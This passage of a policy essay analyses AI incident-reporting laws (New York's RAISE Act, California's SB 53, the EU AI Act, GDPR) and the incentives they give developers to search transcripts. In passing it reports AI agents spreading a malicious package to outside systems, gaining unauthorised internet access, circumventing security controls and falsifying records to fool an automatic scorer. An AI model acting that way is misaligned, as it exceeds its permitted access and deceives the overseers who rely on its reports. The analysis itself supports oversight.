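Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. The definition of an incident matters more, because it excludes nearly all output flagged after delivery. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside systems, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The Hugging Face intrusion might count under the definition's fourth heading, since some agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

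Neither law requires the developer to tell the people affected. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so a victim could not obtain one by requesting it. Members of the public can report incidents, but only those they know about. From 2028, the new office will publish only anonymised totals each year.

In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report. The law does not affect other legal claims, so an injured person could still sue for negligence.

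### OpenAI's request to Congress

In early September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web. This requirement would cover far more than the state laws do, because it would apply even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, and so might the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May. Researchers then reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed.

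A notice duty of this kind would be most useful if the deadline ran from a credible alert, even an unconfirmed one, and if the notice also went to the owners of the affected systems. Hugging Face's staff spent a week repairing the damage without knowing who had caused it, and a confidential letter to a government office would not have helped them.

The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA remains voluntary, so for now most of the pressure comes from the states. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Under New York's law, the new office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rule if the federal text is at least about as strict. A developer that chose this option would break New York law if it failed to follow the federal text, so even voluntary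 federal guidance could become binding on it.

### Which clock starts when

In a hypothetical case set in late 2028, a health authority in an EU country uses an AI agent to decide who receives free home oxygen. A large American developer built both the agent and its underlying model, and first sold the agent that year. On day 0, the agent confuses two patients, D and E. It ends D's oxygen supply and sends D a letter that quotes E's diagnosis. On day 3, D is taken to hospital seriously ill, but survives. The developer's offline monitor flags the decision on day 60, and the developer alerts the health authority the same day. Staff confirm the error on day 65.

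The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as well, because E's medical data went to the wrong person.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Occurrence: the system writes the log | The health authority may delete it after about day 183 |
| AI Act, correction | Discovery: the developer has reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately |
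| AI Act, serious incident | Discovery | Immediately once a causal link is likely; at the latest day 75, or day 80 if only confirmation counts as awareness |
| GDPR, report to the data protection authority | Discovery | Day 63, or day 68 if only confirmation counts |
| GDPR, notice to E | Discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to E is high |
| SB 53 | Discovery | None, because this is not a critical safety incident; otherwise day 75 or 80 |
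| RAISE Act | Reasonable belief or confirmation, whichever comes first | None, for the same reason; otherwise between day 63 and day 68 |

Under these rules, no reporting deadline runs from day 0, so the 60 days in which nobody noticed the error don't count against anyone. The 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't have counted either. Only the log's retention period starts on day 0, which puts D at a disadvantage. If someone had first flagged the error on day 200, the health authority could already have lawfully deleted the record that explains the decision.

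The two organisations face more legal risk from the five days of checking than from the 60 days before them. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain of one, after a short investigation. Anyone who opened D's letter would see E's diagnosis in it within minutes, so the health authority would be unwise to count its reporting deadline from day 65. It takes longer to establish that the lost oxygen supply put D in hospital, but the AI Act requires only a reasonable likelihood that it did.

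The developer sends its report to the AI Office, because the Omnibus makes that office responsible for most agents whose developer also built the underlying model. The health authority has to tell E, since exposing a diagnosis is likely to create a high risk. But none of the rules in the table expressly requires anyone to tell D about the mistake, though national law on public decisions may well require someone to do so. The AI Act entitles D to know that an AI system was involved in the decision and to ask for an explanation, but this is of little use to someone who has no reason to suspect an error. Whatever the law requires, the health authority should call D on day 60, before it has confirmed anything, because D may still be without oxygen.

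A contract can also create a duty to tell those affected. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with AI suppliers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach their own. Such terms protect business customers, but patients such as D have no contract with the developer, and neither did the security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package.

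### Whether the rules reward not looking

If every reporting duty starts only when a company knows about an incident, a company can avoid them all by not searching its transcripts. The Next Web makes this point about Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, which showed how expensive such a search can be. Lowenstein Sandler adds that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the company that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event.

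An example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a company suspects that its transcripts contain one reportable incident. Searching for it would cost $500,000, and reporting it would cost another $2 million through consequences such as claims and lost customers. If the company doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that an outsider discovers the incident.

| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Search and report | $2.5 million |
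| Don't search | $400,000 |

Searching for incidents would cost a company less than not searching only if the law added a penalty of more than $10.5 million whenever an outsider found an incident the company had not looked for. New York's highest penalty is $3 million, and it applies to failing to report an incident, not to failing to search for one. In the EU, the AI Office also loses its power to fine five years after an infringement ends, even if nobody has discovered the infringement by then.

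The calculation leaves out an important benefit of searching, that a company can stop the harm before it grows. Anthropic began its search in July even though none of these laws required it to, but only after OpenAI's disclosure. So companies sometimes search despite the incentive not to, but one in financial trouble or under less public scrutiny might not.

The laws already close part of the gap, because "reason to consider" in the EU and "reasonable belief" in New York mean that a company can't put off its duties by leaving a credible flag unread or unconfirmed. This would matter in a case like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which staff traced to its source without stopping the test. The wording doesn't help when a company has no monitor to raise a flag.

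Lawmakers could require monitoring, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, whose providers must follow a monitoring plan after sale. But the Omnibus dropped the Commission's power to impose a binding template for that plan, to give providers more flexibility. A provider could therefore choose a plan that finds little, such as one that reads only 0.2% of traffic. New York requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and penalises them if they don't follow their own procedure, but it also lets them decide how thoroughly to search. A stronger rule would set a minimum share of traffic to monitor and require tests of the monitoring with planted cases.

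Audits and whistleblowers instead make it more likely that somebody else finds the incident. If that chance rose from 20% to 80% in the example, a penalty of a little over $1.1 million would be enough to make searching worthwhile. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office will be able to inspect premises, copy records, order a company to keep data and appoint independent auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final RAISE Act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. California's law, by contrast, protects employees who report serious dangers.

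A law could also make reporting cheaper for companies that find their own mistakes. New York's confidentiality rule and the EU's acceptance of incomplete first reports both do this to some extent. Suppose lower fines and less public damage halved the cost of reporting for a company that came forward on its own. If others had an 80% chance of discovering the mistake, searching and reporting would cost $1.5 million and not searching would cost $1.6 million, so the law would need no extra penalty.

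Early disclosure should reduce a company's fines, but not what it owes the people it harmed. If it also protected the developer from D's claim, D would be paying for the incentive. A regulator can keep a report from the public for a while, but it should treat the company leniently only if the company has already told everyone who can still protect themselves.
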